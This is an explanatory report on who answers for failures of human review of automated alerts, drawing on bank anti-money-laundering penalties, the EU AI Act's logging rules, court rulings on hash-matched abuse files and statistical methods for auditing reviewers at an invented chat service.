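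LaFontaine also had a precedent to learn from. In March 2010, FinCEN announced a $110 million penalty against Wachovia Bank, the agency's largest against a financial institution up to then (*Civil Money Penalty Assessed Against Wachovia Bank*, 2010). Wachovia handled more than six million wire transfers a month for foreign banks. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010), Wachovia routinely adjusted its software to keep alerts on those banks at about 300 a month because it didn't have the staff to review more.

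Even 300 alerts were hard to review properly, since each covered an average of 1,400 transactions and some covered 30,000. The unit responsible had started in 2005 with as few as three people. After Wachovia removed the caps in April 2009, the monthly number of alerts fluctuated and sometimes exceeded 500. The earlier steady total had been a warning sign, because the amount of suspicious activity is unlikely to stay the same from month to month.

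Wachovia's third line, internal audit, didn't solve the problem either. FinCEN found that it had not tested the monitoring system adequately or checked whether the problems it raised with management were fixed. U.S. Bank kept its own caps for four years after this case became public.

LaFontaine's penalty was about a quarter of one percent of the bank's. Whether that was enough is debatable, but it was reasonable to hold him responsible, because he had received the warnings and was senior enough to act on them. The case against a compliance officer who asks for more staff and doesn't get them would be much weaker. Penalising such people could drive good candidates away from the job.

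The chief executive and the board are harder to judge. They can't be blamed for ignoring the caps if their subordinates hid them, but they could still have asked how the bank managed to monitor $340 billion in assets with 30 investigators.

### Naming the responsible person in advance

LaFontaine's penalty came about six years after the caps ended. Some rules try to settle earlier who will have to answer for a failure.

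US banks must designate someone to coordinate and monitor day-to-day compliance with the anti-money-laundering rules. U.S. Bank had such an officer, but FinCEN said this wasn't enough if the officer lacked the authority, resources or time to do the job. FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program*, guidance that US bank examiners share, makes the board responsible for giving the officer authority, independence and access to resources. One sign of real authority is that senior managers consult the officer before changing systems that affect compliance.

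FinCEN (2026) proposed new rules in April that would also require the officer to be in the United States and accessible to regulators. Anyone who tests the programme would have to be independent of it, so U.S. Bank's arrangement with Searchspace would still not comply. But the proposal would discourage examiners from second-guessing a bank's reasonable decisions about resources. Examiners would instead ask whether those decisions followed from a sound assessment of risk, and whether the bank knew, or should have known, that a shortage of resources could stop its programme from working.

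U.S. Bank would probably fail that test too, because its own staff had documented the shortage. A bank that had never tested below its threshold would have fewer damaging documents, so examiners would need to take "should have known" seriously to avoid rewarding banks for not looking. The law firm newsletter *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve followed in July with a matching proposal, under which it would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures. The rules were still proposals in late October 2026, so the existing duty to designate an officer remained in force.

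The UK goes further in tying particular duties to particular people. Its Senior Managers Regime, which the parliamentary commission had recommended, took effect for banks in March 2016 and later expanded to most other financial firms. Regulators must approve senior managers before they take up their posts, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulators can take action against the manager responsible for that area, but they must show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

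Under this system, an executive with a written responsibility for financial crime controls couldn't easily claim that someone else was responsible for alert caps, but they could still argue that they had taken reasonable steps. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee a supplier before a computer migration. The migration left many customers unable to use their accounts.

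The UK is now loosening the regime. Most of the first changes took effect on 24 April 2026, and the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) describes them as reducing unnecessary burden, including on statements of responsibilities. HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) reports that the government and regulators want to halve the regime's overall burden while keeping "robust individual accountability". The later changes need new legislation and, according to FCA (2026), include a replacement for the certification rules, which cover staff below senior manager level. Firms therefore still have to record who is responsible for what, but with less paperwork.

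For AI companies, the closest equivalent is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, makers of the most capable models commit to dividing responsibility for serious risks into four parts:

- Oversight, which can go to a board committee or a suitable independent body.
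- Ownership, which can go to the executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development.
- Support and monitoring, which can go to an executive who doesn't run those activities, such as a chief risk officer.
- Assurance, which can go to a head of internal audit or an outside assessor.

This is the three lines model with a board above it. Signatories also commit to giving the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An AI company that capped alerts against its safety team's advice could be breaking that commitment, but only if the alerts concerned the "systemic" risks that the code covers, such as help with making biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The code would probably cover a detector for people seeking bioweapons, but not one for users who threaten a former manager.

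The code also lets each company choose its own executives without a regulator's approval. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to give reviewers authority and support, but it doesn't make any executive personally responsible for doing so.

### The person nearest the machine

When nobody settles these questions, the person closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, although they had little control over it, while the system's reputation survives. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

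One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many accounts attribute to operator error. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to think it was closed. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings.

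An alert reviewer is in a similar position. Suppose managers at the invented service raise the target for a shift from 60 alerts to 90, and a reviewer dismisses a real threat at the end of that shift. After an attack, investigators would find the reviewer's name beside the wrong verdict, but they would have to look elsewhere to find out who had raised the target.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what the human is for. They describe nine possible roles: correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, slowing it down, making its decisions seem legitimate, treating the people affected with dignity, taking responsibility, standing in for human values, preserving a job and helping users deal with the system.

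Each role needs different working conditions. A reviewer who is there to correct errors needs time, information and the power to disagree, while one who is there to take the blame needs only access to the system. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to decide which role they intend and make sure the person can perform it. They also warn that the roles can conflict. For instance, fear of blame can make a reviewer worse at correcting the detector's false alerts.

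The opposing view is that people decide more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the decision. A 2000 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gives this some support. Students worked on a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes, and those who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The evidence for executives is weaker. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the Senior Managers Regime in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed reported better behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator.

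FinCEN held U.S. Bank and a senior executive responsible, so the investigators, who were closest to the software, did not become a moral crumple zone. FinCEN could do this because employees had put their warnings in writing and the test results had survived. There was also little to blame the investigators for, since most of the damage involved alerts that the caps kept from reaching them.

The anti-money-laundering officers were more exposed. They held the post that the law requires but couldn't hire the people they needed. If they had raised their concerns only in conversation, they would have been obvious people to blame.

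The case is also difficult for the opposing view, because LaFontaine had a senior title, real influence and repeated warnings, and the caps still stayed. But he may have thought a personal penalty unlikely, and no British-style statement of responsibilities made the caps explicitly his responsibility. The case is also weak evidence of how often accountability works, because a bank whose executive reads the first memo and hires more investigators doesn't end up in a FinCEN penalty notice.

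Authority and accountability at the top can still fail if one executive controls what the board hears. The FFIEC lists clear lines of communication to the board among the signs that a compliance officer is independent. A bank or chat service could go further by having the officer send below-threshold results and refused staffing requests directly to a board committee. An executive could still argue against hiring more reviewers, but couldn't keep the request from the committee.

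## What the record of a review must contain

FinCEN's case against U.S. Bank relied on surviving written warnings. Anyone who investigates a single alert needs similar evidence, and much of it disappears unless the system saves it immediately. Engineers retrain detectors, and a reviewer who reads 60 alerts a day won't remember a particular one a year later. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but a log can probably meet that requirement without showing what the reviewer decided.

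### One alert, recorded in full

Take the alert about the user who complained about a former manager and later asked what a rifle costs. At the invented chat service, a complete record of it could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | Alert 48213, account 77105, 14 messages from 3 to 5 March | Which messages the alert concerned |
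| Detector version and threshold | Version 4.2, threshold 0.80 | Whether the same messages would raise an alert today |
| Score and time of alert | 0.83, 5 March, 21:14 | How serious the case looked and how long it waited |
| What the screen showed | Six messages from 5 March, rifle question highlighted; reviewer opened the other eight at 20:05 | Whether the reviewer could have seen the warning signs |
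| Reviewer and times | Reviewer 31, opened 8 March, 20:02, decided 20:09 | Who decided, and whether they had time to read |
| Decision | Escalate | Whether the reviewer agreed with the detector |
| Reason | Asked when car parks empty, a day after complaining about ex-manager | Which evidence the verdict rested on |
| Escalations | Investigator 7: call police. Investigator 12: don't call, no stated intent | Who stopped the case, and who disagreed |
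| Action taken | Account banned 22:46, no police referral | Whether anyone carried out the decision |
| Later outcome | 2 April: staff find a second account. 8 September: no known violence | Whether the decision was right |

The times show that the alert waited almost 71 hours and that the review took seven minutes. If the service kept only the time of the decision, nobody could tell whether a slow reviewer or a long queue caused the delay.

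The record should include the detector's version and the alert threshold along with the score, because a score of 0.83 means little without them. If the service kept a copy of that version, an investigator can run it on the same messages. The record should also state which escalation criteria applied on the day of the review. OpenAI loosened its criteria for calling the police after it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, so anyone judging how it handled the account needs the older criteria.

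The contents of the reviewer's screen are probably the easiest part of the record to lose, because software assembles them for a few minutes and then discards them. In Allegheny County, researchers could study how call screeners responded to wrong risk scores because they knew which scores the tool had displayed. If the county had overwritten the faulty scores when it repaired the tool, nobody could have identified the workers who saw them. Even a perfect copy of the screen doesn't prove that the reviewer read the messages on it.

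When an alert is escalated, the record must include a separate entry for each person involved, giving their view and written before the group decides. Such entries would do much to settle whether OpenAI's leaders overruled their reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case.

The outcome will often stay unknown, so the entry should give the date of the last check and where the information came from.

Dismissed alerts need the same fields as escalated ones. The invented service's reviewers dismiss about 952 of their 1,009 daily alerts, or 94%, including an average of 1.8 that concern dangerous accounts. If the service kept full records only of escalated cases, it would have almost no information about its reviewers' worst mistakes.

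Few organisations seem close to this standard. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes Sharma's assessments of about a dozen organisations that use AI systems. When asked for evidence of human oversight, teams typically pointed to an organisational chart. They lacked a named reviewer, a statement of what that person could decide and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. Sharma is a consultant with a commercial interest in finding gaps, and a dozen clients is a small sample, but the missing items are basic.

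### What the AI Act's logs have to show

The European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out the main logging duty. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the events it can record must be relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it
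- helping the deployer monitor it in use.

Article 19 requires providers to keep any of these logs that are under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law provides otherwise. If a hospital's warning system runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier may hold all the logs, so the hospital should settle in the contract how it can get them. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

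Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include what those people concluded or why. Other high-risk systems have no such list, so software that flags life-threatening emergency calls could log each call, score and fault but not whether the call-taker accepted the alert.

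A regulator could argue more broadly that staff decisions are among the events "relevant for" monitoring, because a deployer can hardly monitor a system properly without knowing how often its staff override it. But the wording leaves the provider a lot of room to choose which events to log. Staff may also make the decision outside the AI system, in a phone call or a separate case file, where the system's automatic log can't capture it.

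Spain's official guidance broadly supports the narrower reading. A non-binding guide from the country's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), lists what a record usually contains, including the time of each action, the model version and settings, the inputs, the outputs and the identity of whoever logged the event. The list doesn't include a reviewer's verdict or reasons. However, in one of the guide's examples, a system that helps employers choose whom to promote records the assessors' notes, the final decision and its justification. AESIA evidently considers this information useful, but doesn't present it as necessary for every log.

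The technical standards could have filled the gap. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The draft for logging, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment in May 2026. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "how the system was functioning", so that an authority or the provider can check that the system operated as intended. Its contents page mentions the people involved in review only under remote biometric identification.

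Under one of the draft's definitions, an expected change that doesn't happen counts as an event, so a provider could still log an alert that nobody opened.

According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 makes intervention by a user or operator one of three triggers for a log entry. The log also includes user identities where privacy permits. But a reviewer who agrees with the software may not count as having intervened. A log of interventions alone could therefore miss every case of automation bias, even if it captured every override.

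According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), neither standard was final in early June 2026. The German standards body DIN refers to a 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on its *Artificial intelligence* project page but offers only the December 2025 draft. Until the standards are final, a deployer that wants a record of its reviewers' decisions should require one in its contract with the provider or keep its own.

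### Older rules for banks and medicines

Banks and drug manufacturers have been subject to record-keeping rules for decades. In the US, the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations require banks to keep records that help investigators trace money. The US rule on electronic records for medicines is 21 CFR Part 11, which took effect in 1997. The EU counterpart is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice, and the table describes the 2011 edition.

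| | What the record contains about people's decisions | How long it lasts | Protection against alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Names of verifiers, for remote biometric identification only | At least six months | No specific rule in these articles |
| US bank secrecy rules | Suspicious activity reports and the documents supporting them | Five years from filing | Records must be accessible within a reasonable time, but no general audit-trail rule |
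| 21 CFR Part 11 | Who signed, when, and whether they were reviewing, approving or taking responsibility | As long as the underlying record | Time-stamped audit trail; changes may not hide earlier entries |
| EU Annex 11 | Changes and deletions that affect manufacturing quality, with reasons | Set by the rules on the underlying record | Audit trail where a risk assessment supports one, with regular review |

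The bank rules require banks to keep records for much longer than the AI Act's minimum, but mainly on customers they report. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a report. This saves a lot of paperwork, but it also means a bank can lawfully have extensive records on each customer it reported and little on those it cleared, who would include any money launderers an analyst missed.

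The medicines rules are much stricter about later changes. If a laboratory technician corrects a test result, a Part 11 audit trail must show who changed it and when, and the old value must stay readable. Each electronic signature must belong to one person, so a team of moderators who share a login couldn't comply. Part 11 doesn't require a reason for each change, but Annex 11 does. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration said it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's own audit-trail requirement, although manufacturers still have to follow the underlying rules on drug records.

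American drug manufacturers generally keep the records of a batch for at least a year after it expires, by which time few people should still be taking the drug. An alert about a violent user has no expiry date, so a safety team has to find another basis for deciding how long to keep the record.

A chat service could use ideas from both. It could store each verdict as a signed entry that nobody can overwrite, and record any change as a new entry with its own author, time and reason. The five years in the bank rules would be a reasonable starting point for how long to keep records of cases that led to a ban or a police call.

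### Making later changes visible

A rule against overwriting doesn't stop an administrator with full access to the database. A hash chain can make such changes visible. A hash is a string of characters that software calculates from a file, and the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) describes it as a "digital fingerprint" that changes if anyone alters the file. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the new record and on the hash before it:

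hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, record *n*)

H is the hash function. A toy version shows how it works. Start from zero, multiply the previous hash by 7, add 1 for a dismissal or 2 for an escalation, and keep the last two digits. Suppose that someone later changes the first verdict from dismissed to escalated, to hide a mistake:

| Entry | Original verdict | Original hash | Hash after the change to entry 1 |
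|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dismissed | 01 | 02 |
| 2 | Escalated | 09 | 16 |
| 3 | Dismissed | 64 | 13 |

The second and third verdicts are the same as before, but their hashes no longer match. An auditor who recalculates the chain can see that someone has changed the first entry. In the toy version, a cheat could easily find another set of records that also ends in 64. Real hash functions such as SHA-256 produce much longer values, and cryptographers design them so that nobody can feasibly find such a match.

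A hash chain doesn't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. It would have preserved the signatures on U.S. Bank's validation reports, although the colleague who signed them had validated nothing.

A valid chain doesn't show that the log is complete, either. If a reviewer handles an alert by phone and nobody enters it, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. One remedy is for the detector to number every alert in a separate system. If the detector issued 1,009 numbers on Monday and the review log has 1,002, someone has to explain why seven are missing.

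Finally, whoever holds the whole log can rebuild it. An administrator who changes the first verdict can replace the old hashes with 02, 16 and 13, and the new chain will look sound. The change can be detected if someone outside the administrator's control already has a copy of the original final hash, 64. The service could send its latest hash to an outside auditor every evening, which would reveal nothing readable about its users. The cryptographers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described linked time stamps of this kind in 1991, and their company later published its hashes in the *New York Times*, where nobody could quietly change them. An administrator could still falsify an entry before the service sends that day's hash, so a service with more at stake should send hashes more often.

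### Why it can matter whether anyone opened the file

In American criminal cases, one detail in the review record can determine whether the police broke the law. US online providers must report any apparent child sexual abuse material they know of on their services to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Providers don't have to search for such material, but many do.

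When a trained reviewer at Google identifies an image as apparent abuse material, the company stores the image's hash. If another user uploads a file that matches the hash, Google sometimes has an employee open the file before reporting it and sometimes reports it unopened.

The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's private files. Under the "private search" doctrine, they may repeat a search that a private party has already made without a warrant, as long as they don't go further. Courts have let officers look at files that a Google employee had already looked at, but they disagree about files that only software has matched.

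In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Luke Wilson* (2021), Google had reported four email attachments that none of its employees had opened. An officer opened them without a warrant and described them in detail to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home. The judges held that the officer had gone beyond Google's search, because he learned what the images showed and because no one had looked at Wilson's copies before. They vacated the conviction. A California state court had already upheld the same search.

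The Ninth Circuit also found that the government hadn't proved that Wilson's images were exact duplicates of those Google employees had seen. As far as the evidence showed, Google had kept only the hashes of the earlier images. There are obvious reasons not to store abuse material, but without the earlier images nobody could compare them with Wilson's.

The Fourth Circuit sided with the Ninth in *United States v. Lowers* in March 2026. A user had uploaded 156 matching files to Google Drive. Google's reviewers had opened 31 of them, and its report identified which ones. A detective then opened at least three of the other 125 without a warrant, which the court held was illegal. The court still allowed the evidence because officers had found the material behind the charges months later, after several intervening events.

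The report in that case was useful because it gave the review status of each file. If it had described the whole batch with a phrase such as "reviewed by staff", nobody could have told which files needed a warrant. The judges also noted how much was missing from the evidence, including how accurate Google's reviewers were and how often its software matched files that weren't identical.

The Eleventh Circuit took the opposite view in July 2026. Google had reported four of Richard Brillhart's files, three after human review and one after a hash match alone. The judges held that the match counted as a private search, because an employee had earlier examined a file with the same hash and the officer learned nothing materially new by opening Brillhart's copy. They relied on evidence that two files with the same hash are the same file. In *Lowers*, though, Google's affidavit described finding "exact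 or very similar" imagery. If similar images can also match, a match alone doesn't prove that an employee has seen the same picture, so a report should specify the kind of match.

Other courts are split too. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in January 2026 that police could view a file that Snapchat's software had flagged, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025) describes a federal trial court that required a warrant for an unviewed file and did not accept the officers' good faith as an excuse. The defendant in the Snapchat case asked the US Supreme Court to hear it. The State of Wisconsin opposed the request in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026), arguing in part that the files on his phone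 would remain in evidence whatever the outcome.

When an employee has viewed the files, a defendant can still challenge the search on other grounds. In another Wisconsin case, a Google employee had viewed the files, and the defendant argued that Google had acted as an agent of the government, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Fourth Amendment-Private Search Doctrine* (2026).

A provider could avoid much of the dispute by having someone open every file, but that would expose its staff to far more abuse material. Police can usually avoid the dispute more easily by getting a warrant before opening the files. The San Diego task force in the *Wilson* case now does this whenever the provider hasn't viewed the images. To follow this policy, officers need a record that reliably shows who viewed which files.

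### Keeping records and deleting personal data

A complete review record also contains sensitive information, usually about someone harmless. The GDPR forbids organisations from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. Data protection law can override the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period.

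Keeping records for six months will often not be long enough. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account about eight months before the shooting, so a service that deleted its records after six months would have had none to show investigators. In *Lowers*, a police investigator first reviewed Google's report almost seven months after it was made.

CEN's draft standard has a more flexible test for systems that could cause irreversible harm. Providers would have to make sure logs last until people can identify the harm and attribute it. The test works well for a machine that injures someone immediately. For a threat detector, the harm might be a killing several years after a reviewer dismissed the alert, and a cautious provider could use the test to justify keeping everything.

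Keeping a record of every alert would put users' privacy at risk. The hypothetical service raises about 1,000 false alerts a day, so after five years it would hold about 1.8 million records of alerts about harmless users, many with private conversations attached. A thief, a curious employee or a government with a court order could read them.

One compromise is to delete the conversations early and keep the scores, times, versions and verdicts. The service could still measure delays and compare reviewers, but nobody could check whether a reviewer had missed something in the text. It could also keep the full text of every escalated case and of a random 1% of dismissed ones. That would reduce the conversations kept from dismissed false alerts to about 17,000 over five years. But the reviewers wrongly dismiss about 660 dangerous accounts a year, and the sample would preserve the text for only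 six or seven of them. If the user of one of those 660 accounts attacked someone two years later, the service almost certainly couldn't show what its reviewer had read. For threats to life, keeping all the text for a year or two under tight access controls seems easier to defend than deleting it after six months.

Deletion also breaks a simple hash chain, because an auditor can't recalculate a hash from text that no longer exists. The service can avoid this by calculating a separate hash from the conversation and a long random number, and putting only that hash in the chain. When the conversation is due for deletion, the service deletes both it and the random number. The chain remains intact, and without the number, nobody can test guesses about the text against the hash. But the entry is still personal data if it contains an account number that can be traced to a person.

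Each deletion needs its own record. AESIA's guide calls for someone to authorise and document the destruction of records, and to suspend it for records that are part of a legal case. Otherwise an organisation could present the removal of an embarrassing file as routine privacy work.

The AI Act requires police to keep a record of a facial recognition search even when they must delete the personal data linked to it. If officers use software to search recorded footage for a suspect's face and a judge then refuses authorisation, they must stop and delete that data. The European Commission's text of Article 26 also requires them to document every use in the police file and show this record to the supervisory authorities on request, apart from sensitive operational data.

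## How an auditor can test human review

A review log can be complete even if the reviews were careless. If a reviewer at the invented chat service dismissed every alert unread and typed a plausible reason each time, every field in the log would still be filled in. An auditor can confirm from the log that the service has a review step, but has to test whether the verdicts are right to find out whether the review works.

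### Why a signature is weak evidence

Financial auditors have had to test human review for decades. At larger listed US companies, an outside auditor must give an opinion on the internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors out of the accounts. Many of these controls are management reviews, in which a manager looks over figures and signs them off.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates these auditors. Its inspectors examined 309 audits in 2010 and found that in 46 (15%) the audit firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the controls. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) reports that auditors often failed to test management reviews properly, and warns that checking for a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective.

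The PCAOB tells auditors to examine a review's design and its operation. A well-designed review would catch a serious error if competent people carried it out as planned. To judge the design, the auditor looks at the review's purpose, how big a discrepancy has to be before anyone investigates, who does the review, how often, and what information they use. To judge the operation, the auditor picks some completed reviews and finds out what the reviewer did and concluded.

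In the PCAOB's worked example, a company has four branches. Each month, the financial controller of each branch compares expenses with last year's figures and the forecast, investigates any large differences and discusses them with the chief financial officer. The auditor repeats a controller's analysis using the same information and compares the results. The auditor also sits in on some of the discussions or reads summaries of them.

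An auditor of alert reviews can do the same by giving someone else the evidence the reviewer saw and asking for a fresh verdict. Three of the PCAOB's other warnings also apply:

- An auditor can't conclude that a control works just because nobody has found an error. A chat service may have had no attacks by users its reviewers cleared, but attacks are so rare that this could also be true of a service with poor reviewers.
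- A test in June may say little about December if the control has changed since. A new detector or a new set of escalation criteria is a good reason to test again.
- Auditors often relied on computer-generated reports without checking that they were complete. If a manager supplies a list of closed alerts, the auditor should check how the software produced it, because the list could leave out alerts that timed out before anyone read them.

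### Following a case from event to outcome

The PCAOB recommends walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff. For an alert, the auditor would start with the original messages and follow them through the score, the queue, the reviewer's screen, the verdict and any action.

Following a test alert all the way to its recipients can reveal a fault between two steps that each work well. At Kenwood High School, an auditor who had followed a cancelled test alert to every recipient's phone might have noticed how easy it was to miss the cancellation, as the principal did.

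The auditor can also start from an attack, an arrest or a victim's complaint and trace how the detector and the reviewers handled the person's earlier messages. But this only works for harm that someone has discovered, and each trace takes a lot of time. Tracing a few cases can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

### Re-reading closed alerts

An auditor can measure how often reviewers wrongly dismiss alerts by having experienced people re-read a random sample of dismissed alerts without knowing the original verdicts. The auditor should also mix in some escalated alerts, or the re-readers will know that every alert was dismissed.

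Suppose they re-read 60 dismissed alerts and find no mistakes. If a share *p* of all dismissals is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no mistakes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 60 alerts, it gives an upper limit of 5%.

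At the invented service, an error rate below 5% does not show that reviewers read the alerts. Only 9 of its 1,009 daily alerts concern dangerous accounts, so reviewers who dismissed every alert unread would be wrong less than 1% of the time. They would have about a 58% chance of passing this test with no mistakes.

The service's actual reviewers dismiss about 952 alerts a day, and 1.8 of those dismissals are mistakes, or one in 530. A sample needs roughly 1,600 dismissed alerts to have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, and reading them takes 160 hours at six minutes each. If the re-readers recognise only 80% of dangerous accounts, they need about 2,000 alerts for the same chance of spotting one.

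Even a sample of 1,600 alerts gives only a rough measurement. It contains three wrong dismissals on average. If the auditor finds exactly three, the true rate of wrong dismissals could plausibly be between 0.04% and 0.55%. Since the reviewers correctly escalate 7.2 dangerous accounts a day, their sensitivity could be between about 58% and 95%.

If the re-readers wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases, they will also flag about 80 harmless cases in this sample. So a panel of experts who don't know who gave each verdict should settle the disagreements.

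The auditor can save time by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of dismissed alerts contains half of the wrong dismissals. A sample of about 315 alerts from that tenth would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong dismissal. The auditor should still sample some of the remaining alerts at random, because the detector may give low scores to the same cases that reviewers misjudge.

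### When agreement between reviewers is misleading

Having two people judge the same alerts also shows how consistently they apply the criteria. But their rate of agreement can be very misleading when nearly all alerts are harmless. Two of the invented service's reviewers would agree on about 90% of alerts if their mistakes were independent, while two people who dismissed every alert unread would agree on 100%.

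Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Each reviewer escalates about 5.7% of alerts. If they picked those alerts at random, they would still agree 89.3% of the time. They actually agree 90.3% of the time, so kappa is about 0.09, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most of the alerts they escalate are harmless, and they rarely escalate the same harmless ones.

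A low kappa suggests that the criteria are vague or the cases are hard. Reviewers with a high kappa may still be making the same mistakes, so the auditor could include some cases with known answers to check their accuracy.

### Times and escalation rates

Some tests need only the log, so an auditor can run them on every alert. The simplest is to compare how long each decision took with how much there was to read. Nobody can read 14 messages properly in ten seconds. But a long time doesn't prove careful reading, since a reviewer can open an alert and then leave the desk.

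Average review times can hide rushed decisions. A reviewer who handles 60 alerts in six hours averages six minutes each, but could have spent 30 seconds on each of 50 alerts and more than half an hour on each of the other ten. The auditor should look at the full range of times and whether decisions get faster near the end of a shift or just before a reviewer reaches a quota.

Override rates are useful for comparing reviewers who receive alerts at random from the same queue, though they are hard to interpret on their own. Over 20 working days, a reviewer at the invented service would read about 1,200 alerts and escalate about 68, give or take 16. If a colleague escalated only 30, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The auditor would then re-read both reviewers' cases, because the reviewer with the unusual rate might be the better judge.

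A sudden change in the whole team's escalation rate is also worth investigating. If escalations fall by half in the week after a detector update, either the alerts or the reviewers have changed.

### Tests with known answers

An auditor can learn much more per hour from seeded test alerts than from re-reading closed alerts, because the auditor knows the right answers and can include as many dangerous cases as needed. If the invented service's reviewers catch 80 of 100 seeded attackers, their sensitivity on such cases is probably between 71% and 87%. Reviewing those 100 alerts would take them about ten hours, while re-reading 1,600 closed alerts takes 160 hours and gives a much wider range.

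The result applies to real attackers only if the seeded ones resemble them. At the European airport described earlier, screeners caught a larger share of fictional threats than of the real items in covert tests. An auditor should therefore write or at least choose the test cases, and keep them secret from the reviewers' managers. A manager who wants a good result could otherwise pick easy cases or warn the team.

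The auditor also needs to sample cases below the alert threshold, because neither seeded alerts nor re-reading closed alerts can reveal what was missed in cases that never raised an alert. If the organisation already takes such samples, the auditor should repeat part of the work and check what managers did about the results. U.S. Bank's managers stopped their below-threshold tests after the results showed that the bank was missing suspicious activity.

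### Who audits, and what they publish

The three longer-established arrangements in this table differ mainly in what the public gets to see.

| Check | Who does it | What they can examine | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing under US bank rules | Internal auditors, an outside firm or other qualified people who don't run the programme | Alerts, case files, systems and staff | Usually nothing; the board gets the findings and bank examiners can read them |
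| Yearly audit under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act | An outside organisation that the platform hires and pays | Relevant data and premises, with answers to the auditor's questions | A report, with confidential information removed |
| Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body that the company hires and pays | Policies, records and staff, mostly by sampling | Usually just a certificate |

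US banks have no fixed timetable for independent testing, although they commonly do it every 12 to 18 months. Testers can read actual alerts and decide whether an analyst was right to close them, so they can run most of the tests above. But outsiders learn about bad results only if a regulator later publishes a penalty, as FinCEN did with U.S. Bank and Wachovia.

Digital Services Act audits cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The auditor can't have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor also makes recommendations, and the company has a month to explain what it will do about them. The first audit reports came out in late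 2024.

An auditor of content moderation can check whether qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints, as Article 20 requires. A positive opinion would mean the platform complies with that duty, but it wouldn't show users how often the staff are right. The platforms' transparency reports are more informative on this, because the Act requires them to include error rates for automated moderation and the number of decisions reversed after complaints. A high reversal rate suggests that the first decisions were poor, but a low rate is harder to interpret because the platform judges complaints about its own decisions.

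In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram users couldn't give explanations or supporting evidence when they appealed against moderation decisions. Meta, which owns both, disagreed that it had broken the law. An auditor could find such a fault in minutes by filing an appeal, but might miss it by only reading the appeals policy and confirming that staff handle the cases.

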